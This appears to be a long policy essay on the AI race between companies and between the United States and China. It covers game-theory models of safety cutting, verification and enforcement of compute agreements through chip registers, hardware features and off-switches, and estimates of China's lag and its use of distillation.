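Suppose no team knows its own skill or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε* / *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut raises the risk of disaster by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens when *s* = *µ* / (*n* × *e*). If that number is above 1, they choose complete safety.

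When *µ* and the enmity between teams, *e*, are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams but only lowers it to 60% with five.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a newer model in which having more competitors also makes a catastrophe more likely. Companies in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. Once the market passes a critical size, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. This is an important drawback of having many developers, which OpenAI and Forethought favour as protection against concentrated power.

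### Whether publishing progress helps

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. The table shows the risk of disaster calculated from their formulas, with enmity set to 1.

| Teams and weight of skill | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
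| Two teams, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows everyone's skill, and enmity is 1, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team. A lead of 0.9 lets it be fairly safe, but with a lead of 0.1 it takes a 90% risk of disaster to stay in front. Publishing everyone's skill can still be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, publication lowers the risk from 78% to 67%, though the risk would be only 50% if no team knew any team's skill, including its own.

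If OpenAI and Anthropic published their perplexity trends, a company that learned how close its rival was might cut corners. The model is an imperfect guide to that risk, because the two companies can already test each other's released systems and so can't be completely ignorant of each other's progress. The teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down.

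Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the companies' top speed. A disaster could end both companies' profits, but only when the more capable company is ahead of safety research. Progress raises a company's own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*.

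The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a rate of disaster over time. If the rate is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the companies can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*) × *α*, pacing is stable but constant racing isn't. Between these cut-offs, pacing and constant racing are both stable, much as in a stag hunt. In one of their examples, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If time is measured in years, these rates correspond to a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster within a year.

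The cut-offs are so high because the example assumes that profits grow extremely fast. If progress affected profits only a tenth as much, the cut-offs would fall to about 5% and 10% a year. Below the lower cut-off, both companies earn more by racing than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma, and an agreement would mainly protect the public. Fudenberg and Koh assume the companies ignore harm to the public, and note that companies that cared about it would pace more readily.

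In the middle range, a company can keep pacing stable by threatening to race if its rival does. This works less well when companies hide their progress. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed and rivals see a new model only after six months, a company that cheats can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. If the delay is long enough, a company does better by cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, describes a race in which stopping is permanent. If the companies monitor each other too slowly, one stable outcome is that both race until disaster is certain.

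Publishing progress is most useful when companies can respond by slowing down together. They could get most of the benefit without revealing exactly who is ahead. For example, an evaluator embedded in a company could quickly confirm that the company was within an agreed limit without publishing how capable its unreleased models were. Rivals would know if a company exceeded the limit, but a leader wouldn't learn that its lead was small.

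### When cheating pays

An agreement can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma if cheats are likely enough to get caught. Suppose a cheat gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if somebody does, and the probability of detection is *d*. The average gain from cheating is (1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *L*, which is negative when *d* is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Inspections that deter a company could fail to deter a government. For example, a company might expect to make $10 billion from a secret training run if it went undetected, but lose $30 billion in fines, contracts and access to chips if inspectors found it. Any chance of detection above 25% should deter it. A government might instead value the military dominance it could gain from a secret project nine times as much as it would mind the sanctions. The chance of detection would then have to be above 90% to deter it.

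This assumes that inspectors catch the cheat in time to stop it from benefiting. If the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, *d* has to be greater than *G* / *L*. Deterring the company would then require a chance of detection above one in three, and no chance of detection would deter the government, because it would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Early detection can therefore matter more than heavier punishment, especially if the cheat might become too powerful to punish.

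*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar argument in words. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, thinks the two countries could restrain AI without trusting each other if cheating were "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in AI research done by AI without people, and on which work to slow or stop if those signs appear.

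In a stag hunt, a country that raced alone would make itself worse off, so inspections would mainly reassure each side about the other. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But false alarms are more of a problem in a stag hunt, because a country that wrongly concludes its rival is racing has a good reason to race too. Inspectors therefore need to be able to show that a country isn't racing, as well as detect one that is.

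### Five factors that favour cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. These factors apply equally well to countries. The table shows how each would change the stag hunt above, in which each side had to be more than 50% sure that the other would cooperate.

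| Factor | What it means | Change to the stag hunt | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side is more confident that the other will cooperate | None | 50%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | 3 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone costs less | −3 becomes −2.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 2 becomes 1 | 33% |
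| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worse | −2 becomes −2.5 | 33% |

Some existing proposals address these factors. Embedded evaluators could increase trust. Withholding chips from countries that break a treaty would reduce the advantage of racing alone. A company would risk less by pausing work on its next model if regulators let it keep selling its current ones.

Trust between companies can also reinforce itself, because a company that is shown more trust has a reason to return it. Distrust spreads the same way, so Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness, to keep one misunderstanding from ending cooperation.

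They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by being first to market, don't all cut corners on safety. The most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. These pressures are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and many of the people it harms may not be customers. A company also can't pay more in damages than it has, which caps *L*, and even a fine that would bankrupt it might be tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

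Companies could set their own rules, but it helps if the government can punish violators. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes. The nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, generally has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One reason may be that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose penalties. This supports Amodei's argument for compulsory rules on frontier AI.

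### What the models leave out

The payoff tables and the Armstrong model let each player choose only once, but an AI race has many stages. If two countries played the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, each could hold back until the other cheated, then race in every later round. Cheating would gain a country 2 points once and lose it 2 points in each later round, so restraint would hold if both countries always expected at least an even chance of another round after the current one. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single round. A country that expected to win before its rival could respond would have little reason to fear retaliation.

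Looking at one stage at a time can also hide the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two reckless players earn 2 points each in a round, while two careful players earn only 1 each. But reckless players build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, careful players earn 59 points on average, while reckless players earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Recklessness therefore leaves both players worse off if the total risk is above about 13%, even though it always looks better in a single round. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise treats the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions.

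Mistaken beliefs are harder to model. Suppose the United States thinks the shared danger of a race would take 3 points from each country, and China thinks it would take only 1. The United States sees a stag hunt, but China still sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the Americans do. If the United States knows this, it will race too. It will also race if China shares its fears but the Americans don't believe that. Evidence of danger is therefore most useful when both governments see it and each knows that the other takes it seriously. A company can also break an agreement by accident if nobody has clearly defined how much safety work is enough.

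Most of the models also treat a country as one person with one set of interests. But a president might benefit from racing even if the country doesn't, for example if the profits come before the next election and the danger after it. A chief executive about to sell company shares may have a similar incentive. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience can make racing more likely even when companies care only about profit. Domestic politics can also favour restraint. Employees may refuse to work on a dangerous project, and voters may punish a government that ignores the risk. Askell and colleagues therefore regard companies that care only about profit as a kind of worst case, and warn that assuming real companies are like this could help make it true.

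## Whether compliance can be checked and enforced

Rivals who don't trust each other can still keep an agreement if they expect inspectors to catch cheating in time. For AI, inspectors would mainly watch chips. They could probably notice a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's, but smaller runs and research are much harder to monitor. Most of the equipment for checking what a chip is doing isn't ready.

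### Why inspectors would start with chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why chips are easier to track than the other things a developer needs. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up very little space. A frontier chip cluster fills large buildings, uses as much power as a small city, and contains little that anyone would buy for another purpose.

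Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training a very large model also takes tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system, because every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin.

The chips can come from only a few places. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins processors to their fast memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments could stop production if they had to, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. The machines that make chips are even easier to track because, as *AI breakout time* points out, a $400 million sale is easier to trace than a $40,000 one. Fithian told Nautilus that ordinary tax records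 would also help, since a company that hides $10 million of equipment from the tax authorities gives up a large deduction.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Under the system that Baker and colleagues describe, companies and governments would declare their large clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the chips did the declared work, that this work followed the rules, that the chips did no other work, and that no large clusters went undeclared.

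A cheat would choose whichever of these violations was hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each of the others but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a careful cheat would hide a cluster and face a 30% risk of being caught, which better power meters wouldn't change.

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. The table lists the register and inspections separately from the layers they support.

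| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and site inspections | Who has chips, and where | Simple tools, but existing chips need a census | Location and size of data centres |
| Security features on the chip | Which code, data and model the chip used | Partly in use, but hackable | Few if the features work, models and data if they fail |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Weaker versions could fit existing chips, the best need new hardware | Models and data in transit |
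| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs | Whether declared work accounts for what the chips did | Needs more research and many new devices | Code, data and models used in the re-runs |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon | Anything staff reveal beyond the agreed subject |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Could start soon | Anything staff let slip |
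| National intelligence | Any violation, even without cooperation | Already in use | Potentially everything |

Several layers of verification would be much more likely to catch a violation than one. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. But two layers that relied on chips from the same dishonest supplier could fail together.

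### Finding the chips

A register would track each chip from the factory until its owner destroyed it. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the registered chips had gone missing, a sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many chips were on the register.

Chips that never got onto the register are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. A census that missed 1% of those would overlook nearly 40,000. That is less than half the number GPT-6 Astra probably needed, but manufacturers have shipped many more chips since then.

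Inspectors could use satellite images, suppliers' records and visits to suspicious sites to look for unregistered clusters. They could also visit data centres during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms. Governments might worry that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

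### Checking what the chips computed

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers. The most direct way to find out would be to use the chip's own security features. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved basic software, and that software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a company's model without seeing its weights or showing the company the tests. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

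Hardware security features have a poor record against determined attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that was certified as highly secure. A government trying to hide a training run would have far more resources, and might control the chip's manufacturer as well. China would have similar doubts about chips designed in America. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

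*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the hardware to certify how an existing model ran is already in data centres, and that providers mostly need to make it available to customers. But it describes certifying each individual output as an unsolved research problem. At the scale of frontier models, it takes too much computing to prove mathematically that a chip did what its owner claims.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can inspect them and they can be much simpler than an AI chip. A network tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare the sample with the declared work. For the tap to have access to all the traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign equipment they now build into or next to the chips. Companies that encrypt the traffic would also have to share the keys.

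Power meters would show roughly how hard the chips were working. Inspectors could then re-run random pieces of the declared work to check that the results matched and that the declared work accounted for the power used. This check would only be approximate. If the margin of error were 5%, inspectors at a site with a million chips couldn't account for the work of 50,000 of them.

The re-runs would need access to a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing them on a small cluster that the inspectors supply and operate, in a building whose exits the company or its government controls. Ideally, the only information to leave the building would be a yes or no. If human auditors had to look at the details, they could volunteer to stay in isolation, an idea that Baker and colleagues credit to Ben Harack and others. AI auditors might eventually be better, because the inspectors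 could wipe the AIs' memory afterwards.

All this needs engineering that has received very little money. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one of the main lines of work, enough to buy fewer than 140 of the chips that the work is supposed to monitor. They expected another $2–10 million for related work in 2025.

### Asking the people involved

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner than the technical checks. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 287 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them did would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be only 18%. A government could choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely. Such small teams would be more practical if AI did more of the research.

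Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder for an employer to silence staff. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues refuse to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. They might intercept messages or recruit someone inside a project. Their findings are harder to use in public, because a government may not want to reveal its source and other countries may not believe its claims. Still, international nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

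### The hardwired pause

Fithian, Holliday and their co-authors want to make compliance easier to check by changing the chips. Under their ten-year "hardwired" pause, the United States and China would have factories replace training chips with chips that can run models but not train them. Holliday says manufacturers could further restrict these chips to running models that have passed a safety standard.

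Training and inference put different demands on a chip. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, note that generating text takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory, while mainstream AI chips have enormous arithmetic power and too little memory. A chip designed for inference could therefore give up much of the arithmetic power that training needs. This alone would slow training but not prevent it. A more restrictive design builds an approved model's weights into the circuit, where nobody can change them.

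At least one such chip exists. The Toronto start-up Taalas built Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model into its HC1, according to *Hardwired*. The company claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, and that its card draws about 200 watts. The model has only 8 billion weights, and one with a trillion would need about 125 chips of the same capacity. The HC1 also accepts small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, so regulators would need a rule for those.

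Chips with a model built into them don't sell well while companies keep replacing their models, because each chip goes out of date with its model. A ten-year pause would remove that problem, but it would create another if researchers found a serious flaw in an approved model after factories had built it into millions of chips.

Governments would register and monitor the old training chips until inference-only chips could replace them. Heavy use would wear some of them out. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives lifespan estimates of one to three years, though these partly reflect how quickly better chips appear. Unused chips aren't under the same heat and electrical stress, so governments would still have to collect or destroy the old ones. Fithian and his co-authors would let scientists keep some in internationally run "preserves" for declared research.

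Mint acknowledges several difficulties. The pause might not last without a good enough census of existing chips. Because nobody could train a rival, companies with approved models could become monopolists that governments would have to regulate. Policymakers might also lose patience. Chipmakers would lose their market for training chips, and data-centre owners would have to replace equipment they had expected to keep using.

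Better algorithms may be the most serious difficulty, since people could still develop them with help from existing models. Suppose a frontier training run takes 100,000 chips today. The table shows how many of the same chips would produce an equally capable model later, at different rates of algorithmic improvement.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
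|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 1,200 | 2 |
| By a factor of 2 | 25,000 | 6,300 | 100 |
| By a factor of 1.3 | 59,000 | 35,000 | 7,300 |

The first row probably goes too far, because two chips couldn't hold a very large model and researchers would learn more slowly without big experiments. But Scher and colleagues cite a recent estimate of a factor of three, and at that rate a training run would need fewer than a thousand chips in a little over four years. Baker and colleagues designed their system for clusters of thousands of chips. Fithian and his co-authors accept that the length of the pause depends on the pace of these gains. A ten-year pause looks plausible only if research slows a lot.

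### Where the checks stop working

*How to Catch a GPU* looks for the size of training run below which governments can't enforce a policy. A summary by the same authors, *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggests that every policy may have such a threshold. Above that size, a pause is mostly a matter of political will.

Training across many sites makes large runs harder to detect. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* reports that the methods for joining distant data centres have matured rapidly since 2023, and studies them as a way for Europe to cope with limited power at any one site. But a developer who spread 100,000 chips over 50 buildings would still have to get all of those chips, so a chip register could work where satellite images failed.

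The register would have to cover more countries every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that most AI chips are in American data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. It also warns that nobody could verify that the owner of a dangerous model had deleted every copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that limits on training would then matter less than limits on use.

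Research is harder to check than training because it takes fewer chips. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a country might do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and use the results openly in permitted training. Inspectors could review training data and code for signs of this. They could also screen the requests people make to existing models, but screening would give little assurance unless it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

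A pause that lets training chips accumulate also becomes more fragile over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a plan in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and start again in 2040. If their compute keeps growing, a country that secretly resumes can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves its rival less time to respond. Suppose catching up would take 12 months at first, and compute doubles every year. It would take three months after two years, and 11 days after five. An inspection system that needs two months to confirm a violation would be fast enough early in the pause but too slow by the end. This is a strong argument for restricting chip production as well as training, as the hardwired pause would, though better algorithms would also shorten the catch-up time.

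Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to gain time to build defences before a given level of AI ability spreads. They don't expect it to hold back that ability forever.

### Making cheats stop

Inspectors will often find something odd that isn't clearly a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand closer monitoring, and have a suspicious cluster shut down temporarily. Knowing who is responsible also helps. If a company broke the rules and its government promptly reported the violation, the government probably wasn't involved.

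For serious violations, governments could impose sanctions, withhold chips, withdraw security guarantees or resume their own development. Withholding chips is the most specific to AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making this penalty automatic by barring exports of advanced chips to any country whose AI rules an international agency hasn't certified. A small country that wanted a data centre would then have a good reason to comply.

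This penalty is weaker against China, which already can't easily buy the best chips and so has less access to lose. Restoring some access in return for monitoring might work better. Baker and colleagues think checks on how buyers use chips could replace some blanket export bans. Fithian thinks the supplier countries could greatly slow a superpower that refused to pause, but that getting it to agree would be much easier.

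Cutting off a country's chip supply also takes effect slowly. If chips last three years and the country replaces none of them, it loses about a third of its computing capacity in the first year. A six-month training run could finish well before the year ends.

A built-in off-switch would be faster. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that generates a random number, which the licence issuer signs with a secret key. The chip checks the signature using a public key built into its circuit and works only if the signature is valid. The number is different each time, so an old licence can't be reused. In the paper's example, a chip needs two licences a day, so a cluster could stop within about 12 hours of losing approval. But nobody could add this switch to the circuits of existing chips.

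Force remains the last resort, as in the draft treaty and the MAIM theory of deterrence. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* warns that as hidden training gets harder to rule out, governments will be tempted to spy on people to make sure they aren't training in secret, and to train in secret themselves. Attacks on suspected sites would then rest on weaker evidence. A government could be reasonably confident about what it was bombing if the target was a huge data centre, but not if it was an office with a few hundred chips.

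### Who would control the switches

The owner of an off-switch can stop chips from running, whereas a power meter only lets its owner monitor them. If the American government held the only licence key, it could shut down a hospital's chips in Brazil during an unrelated trade dispute. Brazil couldn't replace the keys because they are part of the circuit.

Baker and colleagues propose ways to keep these powers apart. The country being inspected could issue its own licences through a few designated chips, while inspectors monitored all communication with those chips. The inspectors would see every licence but couldn't refuse one. If governments wanted a switch, they could require several parties to approve its use. Buterin's three-signature plan instead limits abuse by making any pause apply to everyone.

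Enforcement depends on officials' discretion as well as on technology. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project says a well-run system that limited companies according to the risk they posed would be ideal, but admits that assessing risk is subjective, which makes the system less robust against a malicious or incompetent government. A limit on chips is cruder but gives officials fewer chances to favour a friend.

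By these standards, inference-only chips that run any existing model are less worrying than those that run only approved models, because the second kind would let somebody decide which AI people may use. A regulator could refuse a model that was good at designing viruses, but could also refuse one that criticised the president. Fithian and his co-authors could reduce this danger by publishing the safety standard in advance and letting several countries approve models independently. However, if approval from any one country were enough, the most careless regulator would determine how safe the approved models had to be.

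Some people object to any restriction on hardware they own. When someone suggested that phone and laptop chips might one day be made unable to train AI, a reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that he didn't want anything on his computer controlling what he could do with it. Most current proposals wouldn't affect his computer. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI chips differ enough from phone chips for inspectors to stop the former and allow the latter. His worry is still reasonable in the long run, because if training keeps getting cheaper, governments will have to either let the limit lapse or extend it to machines like his.

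## Whether a country that slows down loses its lead

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The objection assumes that Chinese companies would keep their current pace, but they learn a lot from American models, so they would probably slow down too. The newsletter ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that the United States could regulate its AI companies without an agreement and would probably stay ahead.

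### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Its researchers give each model a score based on many tests. For each day, they measure how long ago an American model first beat that day's best Chinese score by more than one point. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

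The scores are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out in December 2025, but Epoch's range is 141.0 to 147.2. At 144.6, it was more than seven months behind, because OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April. At 147.2, it would have matched o3 and been about four months behind.

Estimates from 2026 vary too. DeepSeek's own paper on its V4 model put the model three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The trend may have reversed by November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months because the United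 States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips and copy models.

Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the real gap about nine months, but the extra two months are one writer's estimate.

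### How much China gains by following

Chinese companies save time partly through distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had caught three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. American companies now use over half their compute for reinforcement learning and similar methods, in which a model tries many solutions to find one that works. A Chinese company can copy the successful solutions and skip much of the search. A small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% when DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model.

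The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to estimate this advantage in months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from the fact that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI ability has grown with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP then estimated from limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

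Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives almost the gap that Epoch measured. The match is encouraging but could be partly luck, since the calculation leaves out Chinese gains in efficiency and every other way of learning from the Americans. ChinaTalk estimates that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less and copy methods that others have already tested. Without these benefits, ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, or roughly 15.5 including the two months for unreleased models.

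*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says distillation gives reasoning models a very useful start but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. If so, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies less than it would if they relied mainly on distilling American models.

### If American companies gave up compute

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's 13-month lead works out to 3.25 months per doubling. American companies that gave up half their compute would fall 3.25 months behind their old schedule. The effect on their lead depends on how far Chinese companies fall behind their own schedule.

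The table shows where the lead would eventually settle under two readings of IFP's estimate. In the first, following halves whatever lead the Americans would otherwise have. In the second, following has the same effect as having four times as many chips, however far ahead the Americans are.

| Compute the Americans give up | Advantage left | Lead if China learns nothing from them | Lead if following recovers half | Lead if following equals four times the chips |
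|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

If following recovers half the lead, the Americans lose 3.25 months of progress by giving up half their compute, but only 1.6 months of lead, because China also loses 1.6 months. If following always has the same effect as having four times the chips, China doesn't slow down at all. This second assumption can't hold when the two sides are nearly level, since a company has little to learn from a rival no better than itself. The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. In both, the United States could give up half its compute and stay ahead.

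But the same arithmetic is discouraging for supporters of pacing. Halving compute would delay American AI by only about three months. A one-year delay, the low end of what Amodei hopes for, would require cutting compute 13-fold, which would use up nearly the whole advantage. Restricting the use of AI in research might slow progress more for the same loss of compute, but nobody has good estimates of this effect.

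### If they delayed release

If American companies kept training at full speed but waited another six months before releasing each model, Chinese companies would have older models to copy. ChinaTalk expects the balance to change little, because China would lose about six months of fresh material.

| China's dependence on released American models | Behind the best unreleased model | Behind the best released model |
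|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 1 month |
| Half | 12 months | 4 months |
| Complete | 15 months | 7 months |

A delay never shrinks the true lead in this calculation and probably widens it. It could still hurt American companies commercially, because customers would compare their older models with new Chinese ones that are often cheaper. It also wouldn't count as pacing, since the companies could keep using their unreleased models to build better ones. The extra six months would help safety testers but wouldn't help with dangers that arise during internal use.

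The result depends on keeping the unreleased models secret, and the longer a company held a model back, the more time Chinese spies would have to steal it.

### Why the lead might be less secure

China could catch up by using its chips better. DeepSeek has made important discoveries in efficiency, and small teams can reproduce breakthroughs quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But this way of catching up still relies mostly on copying, so it would slow down if the Americans made fewer breakthroughs. ChinaTalk also cites the Epoch researcher Anson Ho, who sees little reason for companies with fewer chips to discover efficient methods faster than companies that can run more experiments.

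Chips are the more serious uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are improving by several measures, but that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply two-thirds of Chinese compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them in other countries. In 2025 four engineers carried suitcases of hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model there. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned chips in Thailand.

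On IFP's figures, doubling China's compute would shorten the American lead as much as halving American compute. Anyone who thinks every month of the lead matters should therefore want strict export controls, yet 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. If China could no longer use any American chips, it would have a third as much compute, which would add about five months to the 13-month lead. No export control could do this quickly, because China already has many of the chips. But controls can work when governments enforce them. After Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that controls have substantially slowed China but are not an absolute barrier.

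The gap may also be narrower in coding than on average, which matters because AI research is mostly software work. Kimi K3 topped the Arena coding leaderboard within hours of its release in July 2026. According to ChinaTalk, coding is where China has copied most and come closest. Gradient Flow, however, describes the American lead in coding agents as large and not closing. Both could be right, since a model can do well on a leaderboard and still be poor at working alone on a long project.

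Coding ability is also hard to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But a customer who uses Claude to write software still has to see the code and many of the commands it runs, and resellers can sell those records to Chinese companies. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but China would depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would affect it less.

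Some people think a lead of months is too small to give up any of it, even if these numbers are accurate. If AI speeds up research, each month will cover more progress, so even two could be too many to lose. Amodei himself says that the American lead limits how far democracies can pace alone. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She also thinks Americans worry about Chinese strengths that matter little to frontier AI. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that can't replace missing chips. And of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She is right that a lead gives no extra time for safety if nobody is ever willing to use it.

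### What Chinese companies and officials say

Some Chinese executives also think that following has limits. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek warned in 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower." But if other companies follow Zhang's example, China will become less dependent on the United States, and an American slowdown will slow China less.

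Others are more confident. Zhang reports in *China's Mythos Moment* that Jie Tang, co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June 2026 that China would match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, by the end of the year.

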